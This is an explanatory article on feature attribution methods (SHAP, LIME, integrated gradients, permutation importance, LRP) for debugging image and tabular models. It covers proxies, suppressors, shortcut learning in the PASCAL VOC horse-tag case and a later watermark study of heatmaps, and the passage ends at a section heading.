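# Debugging machine learning models with feature attribution: proxies, correlated features and unstable explanations

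## What feature attribution measures and how it is computed

Feature attribution is a family of methods that score each input of a machine learning model by how much it contributed to the model's output. A developer whose model turns down a loan or finds a tumour in a scan can use the scores to see which columns or pixels affected the answer, then look for faults that accuracy figures don't reveal. Free software can compute the scores in a few lines of code. Interpreting them is harder, partly because they depend on settings that users rarely look at, and partly because people tend to read more into a score than it measures.

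### Models, features and scores

A model here is a function. Training starts from a table of past cases, where each row holds some inputs, called features, and a known answer, called the target. It adjusts the function's internal numbers until the outputs come close to the targets. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use the example of a neural network that predicts what will happen to patients in critical care. Age and existing illnesses are features, and death is the target. In a photograph each pixel is a feature, and in a text each word can be one. After training, the developer freezes the function and applies this frozen function, $f$, to new cases.

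Attribution can be global or local. A global method gives a feature such as age one score for the whole model, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient. In a linear model $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, the coefficient $\beta_i$ is a reasonable global score for feature $i$, and the product $\beta_i x_i$ is a reasonable local one.

Scoring a feature by $\beta_i x_i$ is reasonable, but it compares the feature's value with zero, which may mean nothing in particular. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that takes height, weight and gender. If men are coded as 0, gender gets a score of 0 for a male subject. If men are coded as 1 instead, and the model is adjusted so that every prediction stays the same, gender gets −10. Every attribution is relative to some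 comparison, and the choice of comparison can greatly affect the score.

### Shapley values and background data

The most popular way of handling the comparison comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Let $v(S)$ be the profit when the group $S$ turns up. To find what employee $i$ deserves, let the employees arrive one at a time in some order and note how much the profit rises when $i$ walks in. The rise depends on who is already there, so average it over all possible orders. With $D$ the set of all $d$ employees, the result is

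$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is $i$'s contribution to the group $S$. The fraction in front of it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

In a model the features take the place of the employees. The trouble is that most models can't run with half their inputs missing, so someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. SHAP, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, fills the gaps from background data, a set of example rows that usually comes from the training table. For a case $x$,

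$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The method holds the features in $S$ at their values in this case, copies values for all the others from a background row and runs the model. It repeats this for many background rows and averages the outputs. This version draws the other features without regard to those in $S$, while an alternative draws values that fit them. The choice matters only when features depend on each other, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) treats it as dependent on the application. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over the background data.

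Suppose a courier's pricing model adds two features, the number of parcels in an order (1 or 2) and the delivery zone (1 or 2), to get a price in euros. In the background data, nine orders in ten have two parcels, one order in five goes to zone 2, and the two features are independent. The average number of parcels is therefore 1.9, the average zone is 1.2 and the average price is 3.1 euros. If the order to explain has two parcels and goes to zone 2, it costs 4 euros, and the scores must account for the 0.9 euro difference from the average.

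Revealing the parcels first raises the expected price from 3.1 to 3.2, so parcels get 0.1. Revealing the zone next raises it to 4, so the zone gets 0.8. The other order gives the same split, as it always does for a linear model with independent features. For such models, Lundberg and Lee's rule gives the score directly as $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average.

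If the model multiplies the two features instead of adding them, the order still costs 4, but the intermediate steps differ.

| Features revealed | Expected price if the model adds | Expected price if it multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.1 | 2.28 |
| parcels only | 3.2 | 2.40 |
| zone only | 3.9 | 3.80 |
| both | 4 | 4 |

If parcels come first, they get 0.12 and the zone gets 1.60. If the zone comes first, it gets 1.52 and parcels get 0.20. The Shapley values are the averages, 0.16 for parcels and 1.56 for the zone, which add up to the required total of 4 − 2.28 = 1.72.

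The adding model treats both features alike, yet the zone gets eight times the credit. Two researchers had cited this same function as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, think the result makes sense, and they seem right. Two parcels is a normal number for an order and zone 2 is an unusual destination, so the zone explains more of why this price is unusual. But this also makes a low score weak evidence that the model ignores a feature. If every order in the background data went to zone 2, the zone's score would be exactly zero, even though the model and the order are the same.

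Exact computation needs $v(S)$ for every subset of features, or more than a million subsets for 20 features. General-purpose software therefore samples subsets, so its scores have some random error. To measure each feature's overall importance, developers often average its absolute SHAP values over a whole dataset.

### Four other ways to get a score

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced **LIME**, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one near a single case. The software makes many altered copies of the case, such as a message with random words deleted, and runs the complicated model on each. It then fits a linear model with only a few terms to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages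 into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME's top words for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

The **gradient** for a pixel is the slope of the output with respect to that pixel's brightness, or the rate at which the output would change if the pixel got very slightly brighter. One backward pass through a neural network computes the gradients for all its inputs, so a heatmap based on them takes little compute. A heatmap is an attribution for an image, drawn as a score for each pixel. However, a gradient only describes how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature model whose output climbs from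 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

**Integrated gradients** are their remedy. The developer picks a baseline $x'$, such as an all-black image, and the method collects the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

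In the one-feature model, the slope is 1 for half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 for the other half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. In practice, computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 runs of the network.

**Permutation importance** is a global method that Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. Shuffle one column of the data, so that each row gets some other row's value, run the frozen model again, and see how much worse its predictions become. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for such measures, write it as a difference,

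$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big],$$

where $L$ is the loss (a measure of prediction error), $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled column and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other columns. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer a ratio, which they call model reliance: 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and 1 means that it makes no difference.

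Permutation importance measures error, so it needs the true answers. The other methods, as described here, need only the model's output, so a feature can have a large SHAP value because it pushes predictions in the wrong direction. No neutral method exists to decide which is right when they disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every such method rests on assumptions and that anyone who publishes scores should state them.

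### Reliance, information and cause

If age gets a high score in the critical-care model, a reader of the chart might conclude that the model relies on age, that age carries information about who will die, or that age is among the causes of death. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and much of the confusion about attribution arises in such cases.

The model $f$ relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the model's output. A feature carries information about the target if knowing it helps to predict the target in the population the data come from. A feature is a cause of the target if changing it in the world would change the target.

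A model can rely on a feature that carries no information about the target. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. The target $Y$ and the feature $X_1$ are unrelated random numbers, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, and the model computes $x_1 - x_2$. On the original data the output is always zero, and the mean squared error is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ stops the two features from canceling and raises the error to 3. This increase of 2 is the permutation importance of $X_1$, even though $X_1$ is useless for predicting $Y$.

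Even a good model can use a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the target but helps the model cancel noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure and not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a model has to correct for age, the suppressor, to judge whether a reading is abnormal. In their simplest version, $X_1 = Y - X_2$, with $X_2$ unrelated to $Y$. The best model computes $x_1 + x_2$ and recovers $Y$ perfectly.

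Haufe and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that phrases like "the model uses this feature" mean much. They point out that if someone changed the real quantity behind $X_2$, $X_1$ would shift by the opposite amount and the output would stay the same. For instance, with $Y = 5$ and $X_2 = 3$, $X_1$ is 2 and the output is 5. Raising the real $X_2$ to 4 lowers $X_1$ to 1, so the output is still 5. By the definition above, though, the model does rely on the feature, because changing the input $x_2$ to 4 while leaving $x_1$ at 2 raises the output to 6. The two descriptions are compatible if we distinguish the real-world variable from the number that goes into the model. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) makes this distinction in its notation.

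Haufe and colleagues argue that methods that give suppressors non-zero scores, including SHAP, LIME, gradients, integrated gradients and permutation importance, can't reliably diagnose a model or its data. This objection has little force if the question is only which features the model relies on, since the model does rely on the suppressor. It matters when a developer sees an odd feature near the top of the chart and assumes that the feature predicts the target on its own. Deleting age from the blood-pressure model for that reason would make the model worse.

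Conversely, a model may not use an informative feature. If $X_2$ is a slightly noisy copy of $X_1$ and the model uses only $X_1$, then $X_2$ has a permutation importance of zero, however well it would predict the target by itself. Ewald and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict daily bike rentals from 12 features, over 731 days. They scored the features by permutation and again by leaving each one out, retraining the model and measuring the loss in accuracy. Both methods put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the records began among the top six, but in different orders. Neither ranking is wrong, because a frozen model that relies on temperature loses accuracy when the temperatures are scrambled, whereas a retrained model can recover some of that accuracy from the season.

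Feature attribution does not measure what causes the target in the world. The inputs of $f$ do cause its output in the trivial sense that the computer calculates the output from them, and Janzing and colleagues base their case for filling in absent features independently on this. But they stress that this implies nothing about causes outside the computer, where the target may well cause the features. For example, a symptom helps to predict the disease that produces it, but treating the symptom may not affect the disease. Something else may also influence both the feature and the target, which Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) call confounding in *Feature salience*. So when a chart for a rejected loan applicant puts salary at the top, a developer can infer that entering a higher salary may change the model's decision. The chart provides no evidence about whether a pay rise would make the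 applicant more likely to repay.

### Proxies, shortcuts and intervention tests

A proxy is a feature that stands in for another variable because the two are correlated. Someone who checks the calendar to decide whether to wear a coat is using the month as a proxy for the temperature. Proxies are common in models and often harmless, but they become a concern when they stand in for something the model should not use. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a commercial system that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, because of worries that it might rely on race, sex or proxies for them.

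A shortcut is a proxy that predicts the target in the training data but fails when conditions change. The standard example is a network that recognizes cows by detecting grass, which works well because cows stand on grass in most photographs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that did well on such photographs but failed when shown a cow on a beach. Ordinary testing misses this problem because developers usually set aside a random part of the same data as the test set, where most cows also stand on grass.

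Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that some of these correlations exist in the world and others come only from how people collected the data. They add that what counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Water in the background is a shortcut if the model should recognise water birds by their bodies, but valid evidence if it should classify habitats. Attribution software doesn't have information about the intended task, so a person has to judge whether a highlighted feature is a shortcut.

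An intervention test changes a suspected feature while holding the rest fixed, to see whether the prediction changes. Geirhos and colleagues repeat an anecdote from animal psychology, which they heard by word of mouth, about rats that appeared to find their way through a maze by fine differences in wall colour. This was surprising because rats see colour poorly. When the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint, the rats lost the ability. Geirhos and colleagues applied the same logic to a network trained on pictures in which stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. It easily classified new pictures of the same kind, but did no better than guessing once they controlled for position, so it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like.

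An attribution score can single out one suspicious feature among thousands, and an intervention test can then check it directly. But changing one feature alone can create an impossible case, such as a newborn who is two metres tall. Sundararajan and colleagues note that when some of an image's pixels are altered, the output may drop simply because the network never saw anything like the result in training. A careful tester therefore chooses plausible replacement values. Even a clear positive result shows only that the model relies on the feature. To call the feature a shortcut, a developer also needs a reason to think the correlation will break, ideally data from a place or time where it already has.

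Developers use these tools mainly to look for three faults. A model may rely on a proxy or shortcut, such as the time of year. It may rely on one of several correlated variables when another would have worked just as well. Or its explanations may change when nothing important has changed, for example between two runs of the same software on the same case.

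## A horse classifier that read a source tag, and the watermark test of that finding

In one of the best-known examples of a machine learning shortcut, an image classifier relied on a line of text in the corner of some photographs to recognise horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues noticed this in heatmaps and confirmed it by editing the pictures, as they reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). The case became a standard argument that attribution can reveal what a model has learned. In 2026 Clark and colleagues tested that argument with their own watermarks and found that heatmaps highlight a watermark whether or not the model has learned anything from it. The horse finding still holds, mainly because the 2019 team did not rely on heatmaps alone.

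Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions. Researchers now use the name for models that get right answers from the wrong cues.

### How layer-wise relevance propagation divides a prediction

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. A neural network consists of units, each of which computes a number from the units in the layer before. LRP gives every unit a score, called its relevance, and splits that score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ (usually the value of $i$ times the weight of the connection), unit $i$ receives

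$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

A tiny network might have two input pixels with brightness 1 and 2. One hidden unit adds the pixels and gets 3, and another copies the second pixel and gets 2. The output is the adding unit plus twice the copying unit, or 7. Working backwards, we credit 3 of the 7 to the adding unit and 4 to the copying unit. The adding unit passes 1 to the first pixel and 2 to the second, and the copying unit passes all 4 to the second. The first pixel ends up with 1 and the second with 6.

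Each unit passes on exactly the amount it receives, so these scores sum to the output itself, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. SHAP and integrated gradients scores instead sum to the difference between the output and a reference output.

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. The LRP-ε variant adds a small constant to the denominator. Another variant, LRP-αβ, treats positive and negative contributions separately and weights them differently.

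### The tag in the horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare how well image classifiers recognise 20 kinds of object, such as boats, cars and horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on it. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures small patches of texture across the picture, summarises them separately for eight overlapping areas and feeds the summaries to a linear model. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The two scored almost the same on horses, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. Average precision measures how well a model ranks the true horse pictures above the rest.

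In the heatmaps for one horse picture, the network's scores were highest on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were highest in the lower left corner. That corner held a small source tag, a copyright notice from the website that had supplied the photograph. The team found similar tags at the bottom of about a fifth of the horse images in the collection. Apparently no one had noticed them in the years the collection had served as a benchmark. Ordinary testing couldn't have exposed them, because the test images had the tags too.

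Two edits confirmed the suspicion. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the classifier had correctly judged not to be a horse, it detected a horse. The second edit matters because removing the tag might have left an odd-looking patch that lowered the score by itself, but such a patch wouldn't explain why the classifier detected a horse in the car picture.

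The tag can't account for the classifier's whole performance, since four fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. Many of the untagged pictures came from show-jumping events, and in those the classifier relied on the hurdles. It used similar cues for other objects, such as the water at the bottom of the picture for boats. When the team gave it a picture of a shipwreck on dry land, it classified the ship as an aeroplane.

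Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one of the models learned to use the tag. The Fisher vector classifier has separate weights for each area of the picture, so it can easily learn that a certain texture near the bottom means "horse". The network had already learned what horse-like animals look like from ImageNet, which has labels such as "zebra" and "sorrel", and needed only small adjustments.

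### Clustering heatmaps to find shortcuts

Inspecting thousands of heatmaps by eye is slow, and people tend to look at the object they expect. The same team therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps of one class so that a person only has to inspect a few from each group.

The software first computes an LRP heatmap for every picture in the class and shrinks each to the same small grid, 20 by 20 in this study. It then links every heatmap to the few others most similar to it, which produces a network of $N$ linked heatmaps. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if they don't. The next step uses a matrix $L$, the graph Laplacian, which acts on a list of numbers $v$, one number per heatmap, as follows:

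$$(Lv)_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j).$$

If the heatmaps fall into groups with no links between them, we can give every member of a group the same number. Linked heatmaps then have no differences, so $Lv = 0$. Each group supplies one independent solution, so the number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are only close to zero. The software finds the eigengap, a sudden jump after the first few small eigenvalues, and then assigns each heatmap to a cluster.

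Clustering the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures produced four clusters. In one, the heatmaps centred on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two centred on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. Neither the raw photographs nor the network's heatmaps of them separated like this, so the tag clusters depended on the model as well as on the pictures.

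SpRAy also found a fault in the deep network, which had looked like the healthy model. The network accepts only square images, so the preparation software shrank each photograph and filled the rest of the square by repeating the pixels along the photograph's border. Photographs of aeroplanes often have plain sky at the edges, so the filler was often a smooth blue band. One small cluster of aeroplane heatmaps was bright along the top and bottom borders, where the filler was. The team had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

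They checked this by changing how the software made the images square. They mirrored the picture's own content, cropped it, or filled the strips with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. On average, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score for aeroplane pictures, with noise lowering it most and sky blue least. In pictures without aeroplanes, a plain filler of a suitable colour raised the score. The network could still recognise aeroplanes by their shape, so the shortcut was partial, but it might cause false alarms if someone pointed a camera at an empty sky.

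SpRAy groups heatmaps by where their high scores are, so it should work better for cues that stay in the same place than for cues that move around the picture. A person also has to decide what each cluster means. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, demonstrate the method on handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, and get one cluster for colour and one for shape. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies it to brain scans. Developers can also use the clusters as group labels when they retrain a model.

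In the 2019 study, the team sorted the horse test pictures by whether they contained a hurdle and found that both models seemed to do better when one was present. But the heatmaps indicated that the network relied on the rider's knees and on the horse, which photographers had often caught from the front in mid-jump. Comparing groups of existing pictures can't separate the effect of a hurdle from the effect of the pose that goes with it, which shows why the edits were worth making. The researchers nevertheless accepted the heatmap explanation for the network without editing out any hurdles, and later work makes that look less safe.

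### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues pointed out that the 2019 study lacked a comparison. The heatmap highlighted the tag, and the tag predicted horses, but a heatmap might have highlighted the tag even if it had not predicted horses. To test this, they needed models trained on images with the same watermark under different conditions.

The watermark test used three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark with a logo and some text appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the animal. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it had no predictive value. The third had no watermarks. For each version, the researchers trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image model, with five random splits of the data and five random starting points. They tested every model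 on all three versions.

The table shows the average AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with class-dependent watermarks | Tested with balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
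| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The models in the top row had learned to rely on the watermark. They did best when it helped predict the class and much worse when it appeared equally often on cats and dogs. Models trained on balanced watermarks did about as well in one test condition as in another.

For the heatmaps, Clark and colleagues put the watermark on every test picture and kept a copy without it. They applied LRP-ε, LRP-αβ, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients) and deconvolution (an older relative of the gradient method). They then measured how strongly each heatmap favoured the watermark's pixels. With $a_p$ the score of pixel $p$, $W$ the set of watermark pixels and $D$ the number of pixels in the picture, the relative importance of the watermark is

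$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{p \in W} |a_p|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{p} |a_p|}.$$

A value of 1 means that the watermark's pixels score the same as the average pixel, and 2 means that they score twice as high.

The researchers set out several hypotheses before the comparison. If heatmaps mainly reflect what a model has learned about the target, the RIW should be high only for models trained on class-dependent watermarks. For those models, it should be high even on pictures without a watermark, because an empty patch in the usual place was a clue that the animal was a cat. If heatmaps mainly mark things that are new to the model, the RIW should be high only for models trained without watermarks. Models trained on balanced watermarks might also use the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it to make the animal easier to detect, in which case their RIW should be well above that of models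 trained without it. If heatmaps mainly mark whatever is visually striking, every picture with a watermark should have a high RIW regardless of the model. The remaining possibility was that none of these explanations would fit, or that several would apply at once.

The results came closest to the hypothesis about striking features. Pictures without a watermark had an RIW of about 1 for all the models. These are the averages for cat pictures with one:

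| Method | Trained with class-dependent watermarks | Trained with balanced watermarks | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no model at all, gave 1.79 on the same pictures.

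Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained ($R^2$). Across all three kinds of training, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue or just noise in training explained 2% or 3%.

In a further test they reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 was the darkest value and 0 the brightest. The pictures contained the same information, and the new models were about as accurate as the old ones. Yet with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding a watermark now lowered the RIW instead of raising it. The choice of baseline probably explains much of this. Gradient SHAP compares each pixel with a baseline, which was zero in this study. Zero normally means black, so a pale watermark is far from the baseline, but under the reversed encoding zero means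 white and the watermark is close to it.

A second study found the same pattern with brightness. The team took 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. The AUROC of models trained on these pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. But most of the methods gave the lightness channel higher scores in bright pictures and lower scores in dark ones, even for models that had never trained on altered brightness. Deconvolution was the exception, giving lightness extra weight in altered pictures only when the model had learned to use it.

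### A feature that helps without predicting anything

Suppressors did not explain the watermark results, because models trained on balanced watermarks had lower RIW values than models trained without watermarks. Suppressors can still be mistaken for shortcuts, as age could be in the blood-pressure example. Their scores can be large, as a two-feature model shows.

Let $y$ be the quantity to predict and $n$ some unrelated noise, both with an average of zero. The model receives

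$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

For example, $x_1$ could be the brightness of a pixel where a watermark covers the animal, and $x_2$ the brightness the watermark adds, which the model can compute from a nearby patch of plain background. The model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ cancels the noise and recovers $y$ exactly.

Suppose $y = 1$ and $n = 3$, so $x_1 = 4$, $x_2 = 3$ and the output is 1. The model is linear, so each feature's SHAP score is its weight times its difference from the average, which gives $4$ for the informative feature $x_1$ and $-3$ for the suppressor $x_2$. The basic LRP rule and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same scores. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar result for a two-feature classifier, where Shapley values give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever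 the two features are correlated.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains this in terms of cause and effect. Both $y$ and $n$ influence $x_1$, which makes $x_1$ a collider. If we know only that $n$ is 3, we can infer nothing about $y$, but once we also know that $x_1$ is 4, we can infer that $y$ must be 1. Methods that score a feature together with others detect that $n$ is useful in combination with $x_1$, while a measure that scores each feature alone does not.

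The score of $-3$ is correct as a measure of reliance. But a developer who took $x_2$ for a shortcut and removed it would make the model much less accurate. If $y$ has a variance of 1 and $n$ a variance of 4, the best linear model that uses $x_1$ alone has a mean squared error of 0.8. The original model had no error, and always guessing the average gives an error of 1, so the new model is hardly better than guessing.

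*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues, like Haufe and colleagues, that a feature should count as important only if it is associated with the target. That seems right for a scientist who wants to learn about a disease from a model. A developer debugging a model also needs to know which features it relies on, and can check separately whether each feature alone is related to the target in the training data.

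### Does the watermark test undo the horse finding?

Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps they tested depend mostly on the picture and hardly on the model. Their experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, partly because the watermark affected even the models that never saw one in training. Those models' AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had a watermark, and to 0.85 when most of the dog pictures did. The logo evidently changed their outputs, so a heatmap that highlighted it would have been wrong only if read as evidence that the model had learned to associate the logo with dogs.

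The figure of 2% or 3% seems to come from pooling test pictures with and without watermarks, so the large effect of adding a watermark counted as variation that training failed to explain. Training must explain more of the variation among watermarked pictures alone. In the table, LRP-αβ gives 2.11 when the watermark was a clue and 1.77 when it was not. The RIW also uses the absolute value of each score, so it can't distinguish a watermark that pushes the output towards "dog" from one that pushes both ways.

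Even so, a developer with a single heatmap could not have told the models trained on class-dependent watermarks from those trained on balanced ones. The first set had learned a damaging shortcut and the second hadn't, but their RIW values were too close to separate them. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar worry about bias, noting that methods which pass signals backwards through a network take little compute but can favour edges. Methods that alter the input measure effects on the output directly but need many more runs.

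The 2019 edits are direct tests of this kind, and the watermark study does not cast doubt on them. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer detected a horse, and when they added it to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Those results hold however the researchers came to suspect the tag. There is also some evidence that the heatmap was a good lead. The deep network's heatmap of the same tagged photograph did not highlight the tag, and editing the tag hardly affected that network's output. If heatmaps showed only what is striking in a picture, both models' heatmaps should have highlighted the tag.

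Lapuschkin and colleagues used different versions of LRP for the two models, so this is not a clean comparison. They used LRP-αβ for the deep network, which ignored the tag. For the Fisher vector classifier, they used LRP-ε and a rule that spreads each score evenly over a patch of pixels. The watermark study doesn't settle the matter either, because Clark and colleagues tested only one basic network design and used the LRP-αβ settings from the deep network, though they describe them as the ones behind the 2019 discovery.

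*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a different kind of map, which traces a model's mistake to the regions of the training images that helped cause it. In one experiment, the researchers planted a small patch, which models could use as a shortcut, in a varying share of the training data. As the patch became more common, a larger share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. The patch itself stayed the same, so the increase must have come from what the models had learned.

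Hiding things from a model gives the clearest results so far. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, score concepts, such as a smile or a tie, instead of pixels. A user types in the name of a concept. A second model, which can match text to images, finds the 50 pictures that fit it best and locates the matching patches in each. The software hides those patches with blur, noise, a plain colour or some other filler, choosing whichever best removes the concept. The concept's score for a picture is then

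$$\text{score} = M(x) - M(\tilde{x}),$$

where $M(x)$ is the original output and $M(\tilde{x})$ the output after hiding. To score the concept for the whole model, the software averages over the pictures and divides by the spread, which reduces the scores of erratic concepts. It is an automated intervention test, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Tokas and colleagues also tested it on a planted shortcut. They put a coloured block, with one colour for each class, in 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the training pictures, and trained a separate classifier at each level. As the classifiers came to depend on the block, they did worse on pictures without it, so the scores of real concepts should have shrunk too. The average size of the scores did fall with performance on those pictures, with a correlation of 0.85 for photographs of faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes.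 For TCAV, an established concept method that needs access to the model's internals, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42.

The researchers never scored the block itself, so the test shows that *Hide and Seek* can detect a drop in a model's reliance on legitimate features, but not that it would have identified the block as the cause. A user must also think of a concept before the software can hide it, and the concept must occupy a definite place in the picture, which rules out cues like overall brightness. Where those conditions hold, the method can expose associations that nobody planted. In nine of ten captioning models, a tie was among the 20 objects that most strongly favoured male words.

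### Checking a suspected cue

A developer who sees a suspicious bright spot in a heatmap can start by checking how often that feature appears in each class. If tags appear on a fifth of the horse images and almost no others, they can help a model identify horses. If tags are equally common in every class, the model may be using them as a suppressor, or the heatmap may just be highlighting a striking feature. This check can miss features that predict the class only in combination. For instance, neither of two coin flips alone predicts whether the coins match, but both together determine it.

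The next step is to make copies of some pictures without the cue and compare the heatmaps, but this comparison is of limited use. When Clark and colleagues subtracted one heatmap from the other, the watermark stood out even more clearly for all three kinds of training. With integrated gradients, it is better to use the edited copy as the baseline. Pixels that are the same in both pictures then get a score of exactly zero, and the scores of the other pixels add up to the difference between the model's two outputs. If that total is close to zero, the cue has little net effect on the output for this picture, however bright it looked in the earlier heatmap.

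Comparing a model's heatmaps with those of a model trained without the cue can show whether the original training made a difference. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) makes this kind of comparison over a whole dataset by dividing the pictures into blocks, ranking the blocks by attribution for each of three models and testing whether the rankings differ by more than chance. But in the watermark test, the watermark's attribution scores were highest for the models trained without watermarks, so a developer who compared only the heatmaps might conclude that the faulty model relied on the watermark less. It is safer to include a model trained with the cue equally common in every class and to compare the models' outputs as well.

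The most reliable step is to edit many pictures, removing the cue where it occurs and adding it where it doesn't, and to record how far the output moves as well as whether the answer changes. Using several kinds of filler, as in the aeroplane test, and making an edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture both help to rule out side effects of the editing. A developer can also build a test set in which the cue is equally common in every class. In the cat and dog study, the AUROC of the faulty models fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on such a set. This test doesn't need a heatmap, but the developer has to know which cue to balance, and user studies have examined how often people can work that out from heatmaps.

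## Looking for a shortcut nobody has named: planted tags in radiographs and cues in text

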